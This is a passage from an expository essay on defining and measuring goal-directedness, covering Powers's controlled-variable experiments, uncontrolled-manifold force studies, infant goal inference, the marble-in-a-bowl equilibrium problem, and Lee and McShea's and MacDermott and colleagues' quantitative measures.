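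A limited range of action has a similar effect. Suppose a rower wants to be as near the line as possible but can move the boat only one metre either way. With currents of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the boat ends up at −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The variance of the outcome is 0.4, well below the 2.8 we would expect if the rowing and the current were unrelated, so we can still detect the compensation.

Now suppose that this rower wants to get as far to the right as possible. The best move is always *a* = 1, whatever the current, so the outcome is *d* + 1. The outcome has a variance of 2, which is what we would expect if the action were unrelated to the current. By the comparison in the first table, this rower looks just like someone who rows to the right out of habit.

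This shows that a goal need not be an outcome that stays the same, and that constant action in varied circumstances need not be a sign of habit or indifference. The definition by adaptation handles this case better, because if someone crosses the ropes, the rower who wants to go right will switch to *a* = −1 once he notices, while the rower acting from habit will keep to *a* = 1 and travel left.

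A maximiser's ranking of outcomes stays the same under perturbation. A rower trying to get as far right as possible prefers any position to those on its left, while a rower aiming for a line prefers positions nearer to it. A regulator such as a thermostat is a special case that can usually reach its top-ranked outcome. The constancy is therefore still in outcomes rather than actions, but a goal cannot be defined simply as the outcome that stays the same.

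When chance is involved, even a ranking of definite results isn't enough. Someone may prefer cherries to apples and apples to pears, but this doesn't determine whether she would trade an apple for an even chance of cherries or pears. The ranking has to include such gambles. A reward function covers them because it also specifies how much better one result is than another.

Villin and colleagues found that an expert's behavior can reveal its ranking even when it can't reach any goal. In a second experiment, they placed three goals of different value in mazes with random walls. Their method for choosing informative mazes often picked ones in which the walls cut off all three goals. In open mazes of this kind, the expert moved at random, which revealed that it valued every reachable square equally.

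## Experiments that vary the means and watch the end

An observer can infer a rower's goal from how little the boat strays when he rows against a current. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, turned this idea into a laboratory method called the test for the controlled quantity, though later writers usually say "controlled variable". The experimenter guesses what the system is keeping steady and applies a disturbance that ought to change it. She then compares how much the quantity varies with how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If it varies far less, the system is opposing the disturbance, but if it varies about as much, the guess was wrong and she tries another.

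### Tracking a cursor

In Powers's experiments, a practised subject held a control stick and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, on a screen. Sixty times a second, the computer set the cursor's height by adding a slowly changing random number to the position of the stick:

*c* = *h* + *d*

Here *c* is the cursor's position, *h* is the handle's position, and *d* is the disturbance. The subject could detect *d* only through its effect on the cursor.

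Powers first asked the subject to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for about a minute. The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. He gives these as typical correlations for the whole series of experiments (the signs are left out):

| What Powers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The disturbance and the handle | Above 0.99 |
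| The controlled cursor and either the disturbance or the handle | Below 0.1 |
| The handle and either a cursor the subject was not controlling or that cursor's disturbance | 0 to 0.8 |

The second row is surprising because the cursor's position had almost no correlation with what the hand was doing, even though the disturbance could affect the subject only through the cursor. A psychologist who looked for the stimulus behind the hand movements, and kept only variables that correlated with them, would discard the cursor. Powers thought this undermined the basis of experimental psychology. His argument applies only where behaviour affects the stimulus that guides it, which he believed was nearly everywhere.

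The cursor could be controlled without this low correlation, however. The rower who left a tenth of each push uncorrected kept his boat within 20 centimetres of the line, even though the boat's position was perfectly correlated with the current. Powers's subjects produced a low correlation because they seem to have moved the handle at a speed proportional to the error. The cursor's position was therefore proportional to the handle's speed, and over a long run the speed of a handle that swings back and forth is uncorrelated with its position.

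This matters for tests that rely on correlations. In Mindreadings' online demonstration *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, a player moves one of three characters on purpose, and the computer identifies which one by correlating each character's movements with the disturbance to it. A program that treated a low correlation as the sign of purpose would miss the rower, but comparing variances would identify him.

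Powers also asked subjects to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the handle and the cursor moved in the same regular pattern. Once the disturbance began, the cursor kept moving in rhythm, but the handle's movements became irregular. Someone who had recorded only the handle might have concluded that the subject was no longer keeping the rhythm.

### Finding the controlled quantity among several

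With only one cursor, there is little doubt about what the subject is controlling, so Powers next put four on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four, the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The subject chose one and held it still.

Powers gave each cursor a score that is zero if its variance is as expected without control, and negative if the variance is smaller. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 on short runs and close to 0 over ten minutes. When he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, it began to wander like the rest, but covering the others made no difference.

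Powers then asked subjects to hold steady some other feature of the display, without telling them which. This baffled most of them at first. Eventually they found they could keep two cursors level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. He counted sixteen features that a subject could hold constant, though only one at a time because the handle moved in one dimension. An experimenter who tested the four cursors separately would have found no control. The test can only confirm or reject a quantity that someone has already thought of.

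### Laws that belong to the surroundings

In another experiment, Powers changed how the handle affected the cursor, so that

*c* = *A**h* + *B**h*³ + *d*

where *A* and *B* are constants. A subject who keeps *c* at zero must make *A**h* + *B**h*³ equal to −*d*. Plotting the handle's position against the disturbance therefore gives a smooth curve, which looks like a law about how the subject responds. But the experimenter chose that curve when he wrote the program, and any subject who kept the cursor steady would produce it. Most subjects didn't notice that anything had changed.

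Powers called this mistake "a behavioral illusion" and illustrated it with a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. If an insect crosses its view by ten degrees, the bird turns its head ten degrees. This match follows from geometry and the fact that the bird keeps the insect's image centred, but it is so exact that an observer might attribute it to a finely calibrated response in the bird's nerves.

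In a more extreme version, the handle worked backwards near the middle of the screen. Subjects jumped across that region to the nearest place where they could regain control. A few complained that the handle was broken, but then performed as well as anyone else.

Researchers can learn about an individual from the remaining errors and delays, but not much from the relation between disturbance and action. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, and the researchers fitted a control model to each person's performance. The fitted models differed from person to person.

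### A perception or the thing perceived?

Powers drew the stronger conclusion from these experiments that "control systems control what they sense". A system can correct only errors that affect its senses, so it keeps its own perception constant. The outside state stays constant only if the perception follows it reliably. A helmsman who holds a compass reading steady also holds the ship's course steady, but it will be the wrong course if the compass is inaccurate.

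In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) found a small case in which perception differed from the outer state. They filmed two people who each held a pen in one loop of a rubber band knotted in the middle. One moved their pen around on a whiteboard. The other, a volunteer, had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot. The researchers built a computer model that only corrected the knot's distance from a target position, and its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the volunteer's.

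With the dot as the target, the model's typical error was 7 per cent of the range of the pen movements. The error fell to 3 per cent when Willett and colleagues moved the model's target about 33 pixels from the dot, mostly to the left. They explain that the volunteer saw the board at an angle, so the knot looked to be over the dot when it was really to one side. The volunteer kept the knot and dot aligned as they appeared from that angle.

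The volunteer's goal may still have been to align the knot itself, rather than to see it as aligned. If someone had pointed out the effect of the angle, the volunteer would presumably have moved the knot to the true position, even though it would then have looked wrong from where they stood. That is good evidence that the apparent alignment mattered only as a sign of the real one. A thermostat with a lamp shining on its sensor can't make this correction. It keeps the sensor at 20°C while the room goes cold, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that its goal is the temperature of the room rather than the sensor reading.

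Powers could answer that the corrected volunteer now controls a different perception, perhaps a judgement of the knot's position that allows for the angle. His theory includes a hierarchy of goals, in which keeping the knot over the dot serves the higher goal of following the instructions. But if any belief about the world counts as a perception, the claim that people control perceptions no longer conflicts with the claim that they pursue outcomes. Powers's claim is more informative as a claim about mechanism, because it predicts that a system will fail wherever its senses mislead it and it cannot find out.

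### Seeing the movement and missing the goal

Willett and colleagues made the film mainly to find out whether viewers could tell what the volunteer was doing. None of the 102 people in their first study could. In a second, online study, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Viewers thought the volunteer was drawing two kangaroos boxing, tracing a map of Crete, copying the other person or doing the opposite.

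In a third study, 40 people were told to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the first group and four of the second found the goal, so looking in the wrong place was not the only difficulty.

"Doing the opposite" is a better answer than the one about kangaroos. If the knot's position depends equally on the two pens, the volunteer has to mirror the other person's movements to keep the knot still, so the film fits both mirroring and keeping the knot still. An experimenter could tell which the volunteer was doing by changing the band so that the other person's pulls had twice the effect. A volunteer who was keeping the knot still would then move twice as far, but if the volunteer was only mirroring, the knot would move. The viewers couldn't make this change because they were watching a 32-second film, in which the volunteer's movements were far easier to see than the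 knot's stillness.

### Two fingers and ten newtons

Powers supplied the disturbances himself, but people's movements also vary naturally. John Scholz and Gregor Schöner used this variation in the *uncontrolled manifold* method, which they published in 1999. The manifold is the set of all combinations of movements that give the same result. It is "uncontrolled" because a system that controls only the result does not need to correct variation within the manifold.

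Suppose that two fingers must press with a total force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. They can press with 5 newtons each, or with 3 and 7, or with any other pair of forces for which

*F*₁ + *F*₂ = 10

On a graph with one force on each axis, these pairs form a sloping line, which is the uncontrolled manifold. Variation along the line leaves the total unchanged, and variation at right angles to it changes the total. If *x* and *y* are the amounts by which the two forces differ from their own averages on a given trial, the two parts of the variance are

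*V*(along) = average of (*x* − *y*)²/2

*V*(across) = average of (*x* + *y*)²/2

Here are four invented trials, in newtons, for each of two people.

| Trial | Ana's fingers | Ana's total | Ben's fingers | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 and 7.2 | 10.2 | 4.9 and 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 and 5.8 | 9.8 | 4.9 and 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 and 4.2 | 10.2 | 5.1 and 4.9 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 and 2.8 | 9.8 | 5.1 and 5.1 | 10.2 |

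Ana's variance is 5.22 along the line and only 0.02 across it. When one of her fingers presses harder, the other presses less hard by nearly the same amount. Ben's variance is 0.01 in both directions. His total is steadier than Ana's because each finger is steady by itself, not because his fingers compensate for each other. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* illustrates that, in tasks of this kind, compensation produces a long, thin cloud of trials on the graph, while a lack of compensation can produce a round one.

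De, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production*, summarise the comparison in one number:

Δ*V* = (*V*(along) − *V*(across)) / (*V*(along) + *V*(across))

This is 0.99 for Ana and 0 for Ben. With two fingers, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the total's actual variance to the variance it would have if the fingers were unrelated. Ana's total has a variance of 0.04, while unrelated fingers would give 5.24. Ben's total has a variance of 0.02, exactly what unrelated fingers would give. So in this simple case the method makes the same comparison as Powers's test, with each finger acting as the disturbance for the other.

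De and colleagues asked 14 people to press with the index and middle fingers of both hands, and varied which forces a screen displayed. When people saw only the total force, they kept it steady by pressing less with one hand when the other pressed more. When they saw only the force of each hand, the two fingers of each hand compensated for each other in the same way, but the two hands no longer did. The total was still fairly accurate because the force of each hand was accurate.

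People mostly stabilised what they could see, which fits Powers's thesis. In the one exception, the screen continuously displayed the total and both hands, but people stabilised only the hands.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to stabilise the total force and each hand's force at once. If the left hand produces one newton less and the right hand one newton more, the total stays the same, but each hand's force has changed by a newton, which is an error if the goal is to keep that force steady.

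### Standing up from a chair

In a two-finger task, the experimenter sets the result to be kept constant. It is less obvious what the body controls when a person stands up from a chair, which was Scholz and Schöner's first example. Nine young adults stood up repeatedly, sometimes in stiff ski boots or on a narrow block. The researchers measured the angles of the body's segments and compared three candidates for the controlled variable: the positions of the centre of mass, the head and the hand.

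The centre of mass was clearly the strongest candidate for a controlled outcome, since most of the variation in posture left it where it was in every condition. After people left the seat, their posture varied mainly in ways that could raise or lower the head, but the head's height changed little. Scholz and Schöner attributed this to the joints being nearly straight by then, because a small bend in a nearly straight leg hardly lowers the head. Geometry kept the height nearly constant, so nothing had to compensate for the variation.

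A weakness of the method, described in *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis*, is that the result can depend on the coordinates in which researchers measure variation. In Ben's trials, for example, we could record the first finger and the total instead of both fingers, and we would have the same information. Variation that leaves the total unchanged then has a variance of 0.01, and variation in the total has a variance of 0.02, so Δ*V* falls from 0 to −0.33. Ana's score falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

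A finding of strong compensation may therefore hold under a change of coordinates even when a borderline result doesn't. When the variables are two forces, both in newtons, there is at least a natural choice of coordinates. The choice is less clear for a whole body. Scholz and Schöner used each segment's angle to the horizontal instead of the joint angles because it simplified the equations.

### What infants expect of a reach

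The adults who watched the rubber band were poor at finding a goal, but infants do surprisingly well with a more familiar action. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants of six and nine months watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two objects, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The experimenter then swapped the objects. On some trials the person reached for the ball, which was now in the bear's old place, and on others for the bear in its new place.

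Experiments like this rely on infants losing interest in a repeated event. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* explains that infants build up an expectation while watching the event, so researchers take a longer look at one of two new events as a sign that it violates the expectation. Woodward's infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the ball. They apparently expected the object to stay the same and the movement to change. Nine-month-olds who saw a rod touch the toy instead of a hand grasp it did not show this pattern.

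György Gergely and colleagues varied the obstacle instead of the object in a 1995 experiment with 12-month-olds. The infants watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then took the barrier away. Infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, even though they had already seen the jump many times. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way did not show this difference.

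*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* combined the two designs. One group of infants saw an agent go round a wall to reach the only object present, and another group saw it take the same path with no wall. The researchers then added a second object and tested whether infants expected the agent to keep going to the first. They predicted that only the infants who had seen the wall would expect this, because the path was efficient only when the wall was there. The main conclusion, given in the title, is that infants can work out a goal without having seen the agent choose between objects.

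The wall matters because reaching for a lone object is usually weak evidence. According to *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who have watched a hand grasp an object with no alternative typically don't look longer when the hand later grasps a different one. This is sensible, because repeated reaches for the only object available don't show that the hand would have passed over another.

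Other laboratories have repeated Woodward's result many times. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports similar findings at five months, and also that infants' eye movements predict which object a person will reach for. Three-month-olds usually look equally long at both events, but Sommerville, Woodward and Needham found in 2005 that these infants show the older infants' pattern after some experience of reaching. Woo disputes that this experience is necessary, and concludes that infants who can't yet reach can still infer the goal of someone else's reach.

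It is also uncertain how much a longer look reveals. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found that looking times and predictive eye movements can give different results. An infant may notice afterwards that something was odd without having foreseen what would happen. The infant could also look longer only because it has come to associate the hand with the bear, although association explains less well the experiments with barriers, in which the agent always reaches the same object.

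These experiments test how observers recognise goals, so they can't settle what a goal is. They suggest that even before people can talk, they recognise a goal by the outcome staying the same, and that they give this more weight when circumstances made the movement necessary or another outcome was available.

### When a rat no longer wants the food

An experimenter can also leave the means alone and change how much an animal wants the outcome. Powers's equations cover one way to do this. Suppose a rat works to receive three food pellets a minute and must press a lever ten times for each. It should press 30 times a minute, or 60 if the experimenter requires 20 presses per pellet. If she instead keeps the requirement at ten and gives the rat one free pellet a minute, it should press only 20 times, and at three free pellets a minute it should stop.

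Powers notes that animals do press faster when each pellet costs more presses, and that free food reduces pressing.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made the food unattractive in experiments published in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind, and others ill after they ate the free kind. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the other rats did.

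The lever gave no food during this final test, so the rats could not have learned there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were bad. But Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after he had devalued the food.

A rat with a strong habit may still press the lever with either paw, or walk round an obstacle to reach it, even though it no longer takes the food's value into account. Changing the obstacles would therefore show that the rat reliably gets the lever down, but experimenters have to change the food's value to find out whether the rat is pressing for the food.

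Okasha describes another of Dickinson's criteria, that the animal must be able to learn that a different action now produces the reward. This resembles the requirement that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Dickinson argued that rats meet his criterion, but Okasha thinks it is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which result. By Dickinson's standards, an insect that flies towards a light is acting on instinct, whereas Nagel could count its flight as goal-directed. Dickinson was asking a different question from Nagel, namely whether an inner representation of the result guides the action.

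### Portia's detours

The hunting spider *Portia* takes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, so it passes an ordinary test of plasticity. But its success doesn't show that it planned the route, because its detours follow a simple rule about horizontal lines.

The rule works because of how the spider's surroundings are usually arranged. Okasha remarks that clever experiments can often make apparently intelligent behaviour look rather dumb. The rule suggests one such experiment, in which the horizontal lines lead away from the prey. A spider that had planned a route should ignore the lines, while one that relied only on the rule should follow them and miss the prey. Success with more obstacles of the ordinary kind would not show which method the spider used.

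## Whether a ball in a bowl has a goal, and whether goals come in degrees

Unlike *Portia*, a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has no rule for finding its way. But it is plastic and persistent by the basic definitions, so they imply that the bottom is its goal, which hardly anyone believes.

Bedau calls this "the equilibrium problem", because the same is true of nearly everything that settles into a steady state, such as a pendulum that hangs straight again after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that if all these systems had goals, the concept "would not be differentiating" and we could do without it. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's heater jams on, the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, at perhaps 35°C. By the basic definitions, 35°C is then the goal, because the room returns to that temperature after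 someone briefly opens a window.

A stricter test would require a system to find another route when its usual one is blocked. The marble fails this test. If someone glues a ridge halfway down the bowl, the marble comes to rest behind it, like James's iron filings behind the card. But a thermostat with one heater has no second way of warming a room either, and a torpedo that always steers towards the loudest sound would run into a breakwater. The stricter test therefore excludes some of the systems that the invariance theorists most wanted to include.

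### Pendulums with rubber bands and magnets

Nagel's answer was orthogonality, the requirement that certain variables be independent of one another, but he didn't make clear which ones. Bedau tests five readings of this requirement, mostly by inventing pendulums that plainly have no goal.

On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must affect the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, because temperature and gravity are independent. Most real pendulums would meet this requirement for similar reasons.

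Nagel might instead have meant that two independent forces must *restore* the goal state. The rubber band then no longer helps, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets this condition, since both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

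A fourth possible condition is that the disturbance must be independent of the correction. This rules out pendulums, but also every other system that reliably compensates for disturbances, so Nagel made an exception for links that the system itself creates, such as the one between an engine and its governor. Bedau replies that a bowl creates such a link for a marble. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing brings the marble back after a push, so the link between push and return depends on the bowl as well as on natural law.

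Here is how an ordinary thermostat with one heater fares on the same five readings:

| What must be independent | Does the thermostat pass? | Does any marble or pendulum pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables that affect the system | Yes | Yes, with a rubber band |
| Two restoring forces | No | Yes, with a magnet |
| Two restoring forces that work in coordination | No | Yes, in some complicated cases |
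| The disturbance and the correction | No | No |
| The disturbance and the correction, apart from any link the system creates | Yes | Yes |

None of the readings admits the thermostat and excludes every marble and pendulum.

Nagel could object that shattering the bowl destroys it, whereas disconnecting a governor leaves all its parts intact. Turning the bowl upside down avoids this objection, because the marble, the bowl and gravity all remain, but the slightest push now sends the marble rolling away from the centre. The marble's return depends on how the parts are arranged, just as the thermostat's success depends on the heater being wired correctly.

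### Energy, and a world without it

The 1943 classification excludes the marble for a different reason. Rosenblueth and his co-authors attributed purpose only to objects that supply the energy for their own behaviour, and a marble rolls back using energy from the push. Heylighen's requirement that a goal-directed system be far from equilibrium also excludes the marble, which needs no supply of energy to stay at the bottom of a bowl. A thermostat, by contrast, needs fuel or electricity to keep a room warmer than the air outside.

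This separates the marble from the thermostat, which orthogonality failed to do. But it also admits a table-tennis ball floating in the air from a hairdryer pointed at the ceiling. The ball drifts back to the middle after a nudge and falls when the dryer stops. It is far from equilibrium, but it seems no more goal-directed than the marble.

The condition may also exclude too much. It rules out the creatures of Lenia, which has no counterpart to energy, even though they recover from many disturbances. Cool and colleagues tested for recovery by sorting a creature's cell values from highest to lowest and comparing the list with a typical one, computed from 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed creatures. They counted the creature as recovered once the difference, averaged over five steps, was within the range for undisturbed creatures.

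The creatures regained their shapes with far more variety than a marble shows. One began to turn as soon as a blanked-out region came within range of its outer cells, before its body touched the region. Another sometimes collapsed into a pulsating form and then re-emerged travelling the other way. A third slid along the edge.

Pointing to the electricity used by the computer running Lenia wouldn't help Heylighen, because a computer simulating a marble in a bowl uses electricity too, and he wouldn't want to say that the simulated marble has a goal when the real one doesn't. A better reply would replace energy with something more general. A blank grid in Lenia stays blank, much as cold tea stays cold, while a creature lasts only because its cells keep growing and decaying in the right pattern. One could say that the creature is far from the blank state and has to keep working to avoid it. The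 creatures would then meet the condition, but it would no longer be about energy.

Cool and colleagues report that Heylighen excluded the ball in a bowl because its return isn't "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". That intuition doesn't explain why energy should make the difference. Cool and colleagues suggest placing balls, Lenia's creatures and living things on one scale by how complex their attractors and basins are.

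### Letting the marble in

Field theorists accept that the marble has a goal. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that people resist this conclusion because they understand gravity so well. Suppose scientists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes search for food. Microbes would then seem less mysterious and more mechanical, like falling rocks. But Babcock thinks they would be no less goal-directed, because their behavior would be the same as before.

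The example works well against Nagel, who made a system's status depend on which laws people know. It works less well against someone who thinks the microbe differs from the rock in a way the new law would not change, such as by feeding and repairing itself.

Babcock ranks systems by how far they can stray from a course and still return to it. A falling rock ranks lowest because it can hardly deviate. A ball that circles a bowl for a few seconds ranks slightly higher, and a torpedo much higher. McShea and Babcock instead rank systems by how many levels of fields and guided parts are nested inside them and how many such hierarchies run side by side. The ball has no relevant internal structure. A dung beetle has several layers of control for steering by the Milky Way, and others for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its hormones.

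These two scales can disagree. A marble in a stadium-sized bowl recovers from much bigger pushes than one in a soup bowl, so it should rank higher by its capacity to stray and return, even though its internal structure is the same in both.

However, the idea of degrees answers Nagel's complaint that a concept which applies to everything is useless. Every object has a temperature, and knowing which ones are hot is still useful. But this defence needs a scale that puts the marble near the bottom and the beetle near the top for some reason other than because we expect them there.

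*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) distinguishes kinds of goal-directedness. It starts from the free energy principle, which describes a self-organising system as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to keep its observations close to what the model predicts. Some systems reduce only the present mismatch, while others have models that extend into the future, so they can compare the outcomes of different actions. Beni and Friston reserve human-like agency for the second kind, and write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

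That excludes the marble, but also a thermostat that only reacts to the present temperature. Beni and Friston don't deny that simpler systems are goal-directed in a more basic sense. Their distinction separates planning from other ways of reaching an outcome, but doesn't settle whether the marble is goal-directed in that basic sense.

### Two numbers

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and tried to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their measure of persistence is

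*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*N* is the number of moves the system makes in some region, *G* is the number of "good" moves that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move there would be good. *P* is therefore 0 for a system that does no better than chance and 1 for one that always moves closer.

Suppose that 60 moves out of 100 are good. On an open line, half of all random moves lead towards the goal, so *R* = 0.5 and

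*P* = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20

At the edge of a grid, a system may have only three possible moves, one of which is good. Then *R* = 0.33 and

*P* = (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40

The same record counts for twice as much at the edge because a random mover would do worse there. In some corners every possible move leads closer to the goal, so *R* is 1 and *P* is undefined, since even a perfect record would not be evidence of persistence.

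*P* can also vary with distance. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a field for a pizza that he can smell only from within ten metres. Averaging over the whole field would hide the difference between where he is guessing and where he is following the smell, so they calculate *P* separately for each band of distance.

Their measure of plasticity is

*Q* = 1/*S*

*S* is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph of path length against starting distance. A system that always goes straight to the goal travels one extra metre for every extra metre of starting distance, so *S* and *Q* are both 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, *S* is 2 and *Q* is 0.5.

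### A bacterium and a finger

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and noted each bacterium's position along it every half second. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were towards the higher concentration, which gives a *P* of 0.045. Most of the other bands gave values near 0.04. With so many moves, this is clearly better than chance, but only about 52 in every 100 moves were towards the higher concentration.

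Measuring *Q* required choosing a finishing line, because the bacteria had no natural stopping point within the channel. *Q* was 0.714 with the line 300 units from the end of the channel and 0.502 with the line 100 units from the end.

These values are surprisingly high for such weakly directed swimmers. If all moves are the same length, a bacterium that makes 52 good moves and 48 bad ones ends up only 4 moves closer. It should travel 25 units, on average, for each unit it gains, so *Q* should be about 0.04, the same as *P*.

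The gap probably comes mostly from how Lee and McShea calculated *Q*. They used the median path length for each starting distance, and they could include only runs that reached the line while the camera was following the bacterium. A simple example suggests that leaving out the other runs systematically biases the slope, although Lee and McShea, who acknowledged this limitation, saw no reason why it should. Suppose a particle moves one step left or right at random, and an observer watches it for five steps. There are 32 equally likely sequences of steps for each starting distance.

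| Starting distance | Sequences that reach the goal, by number of steps taken | Median path length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 after 1 step, 4 after 3, 2 after 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 after 2 steps, 4 after 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 after 3 steps, 3 after 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 after 4 steps | 4 |
| 5 | 1 after 5 steps | 5 |

The slope is 1, so a particle that moves completely at random gets a perfect *Q*. The observer never sees the long, wandering runs finish, so only the direct ones count.

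In the second demonstration, Lee and McShea hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9 grid. One person, starting from the centre, moved a finger along the grid lines to find the source, and did this 40 times with the source in a new place each time. On average he first felt the heat about four squares, or 10 centimetres, from the source. *P* ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was highest where he could feel the heat. *Q* was only 0.176.

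*P* was usually above zero even where he couldn't feel anything. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and tended to avoid them to cover new ground, which made his moves better than random. They treat this as a distortion that a better estimate of *R* would remove. But searching new ground is part of how a person pursues a hidden goal, much as Taylor's woman looks for her keys in one room after another. Correcting for this searching would remove some of the purposefulness that the measure is supposed to detect.

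The grid also lowered *Q*. Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line, but the finger had to follow the grid lines. A source three squares across and four squares up is 5 units away, but the shortest path to it along the grid is 7 units, so even someone who knew where the source was would score less than 1.

Lee and McShea do not conclude that the person was more persistent than the bacteria, or the bacteria more plastic than the person. Goal-directedness depends on both the organism and its surroundings, and both differed between the two cases. They note that a person placed in the bacteria's channel would be concerned with drowning, not food. It would be hard to design two tasks that were alike in the respects that matter to each species, as a fair comparison would require.

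They do conclude from the contrast that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness may be a composite, as some psychologists think intelligence is. This is difficult to reconcile with their refusal to compare the two cases. If the difference between 0.714 and 0.176 is mainly due to the camera and the grid, it can't show that plasticity varies separately from persistence. Their thought experiment is better evidence. One person zigzags constantly towards a goal, so nearly every move brings him slightly closer, but his path is very long. Another mostly shuffles about without getting anywhere and occasionally dashes a long way straight towards the goal. The first has the higher *P* and the second has the higher *Q*, because the second person's moves vary greatly in length.

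### The marble's score

A marble released from the side of a bowl takes the most direct path to the bottom, and every move brings it closer until it arrives. Its *P* and *Q* are therefore both 1, the highest possible scores and far above those of the bacteria or the person. If the experimenter keeps counting while the marble rolls past the bottom and back, about half its moves are bad and *P* falls almost to 0. A spoonful of honey in the bowl would stop the swinging and bring *P* back to 1.

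So these measures don't provide the scale that field theorists need. Babcock ranks a system by how far it can stray and still recover, but *P* measures only how consistently it moves closer. The marble moves closer with perfect consistency, partly because it can do little else.

An experimenter could count gravity as an outside influence and include it in *R*, as Lee and McShea recommend for forces unrelated to the goal. *R* would then be 1 and *P* would be undefined. But the two sides disagree about whether gravity is an outside influence or the marble's means of reaching its goal.

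Lee and McShea state that no value of *P* or *Q* shows whether a system has a goal. Someone has to name and locate the goal before counting any moves. For instance, the finish lines in the bacteria's channel were arbitrary, and nothing suggests that the bacteria were trying to reach either one.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The definition that Rajcic and Søgaard examined comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It rests on Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The full measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal.

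The system needn't be good at reaching the goal. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, this behaviour gives each option *d* a probability proportional to

e^(β*U*(*d*))

*U*(*d*) is the value of the option for the supposed goal, and β represents competence. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. The score for a choice among *n* options is the average of

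ln(probability the model gave to the option chosen) − ln(1/*n*)

using whichever β predicts best.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse can smell which side it is on and goes there 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that side a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

Other mice would get the following scores. The *P* column treats each choice as a move, with *R* = 0.5.

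| Chance of going towards the cheese | *P* | Maximum entropy goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese predicts both mice's movements equally well. They mention that one could give the fleeing mouse a negative score instead. Lee and McShea designed their measures only for goals that attract, so the measures don't cover a rabbit fleeing from a fox.

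The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal region without being blown over a cliff. They varied the region's length from one to four squares and used an agent that behaved as well as possible each time. They also ran a version of the measure that searches for the goal that best predicts the agent's behavior.

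| Squares in the goal region | Score for the goal the researchers set | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

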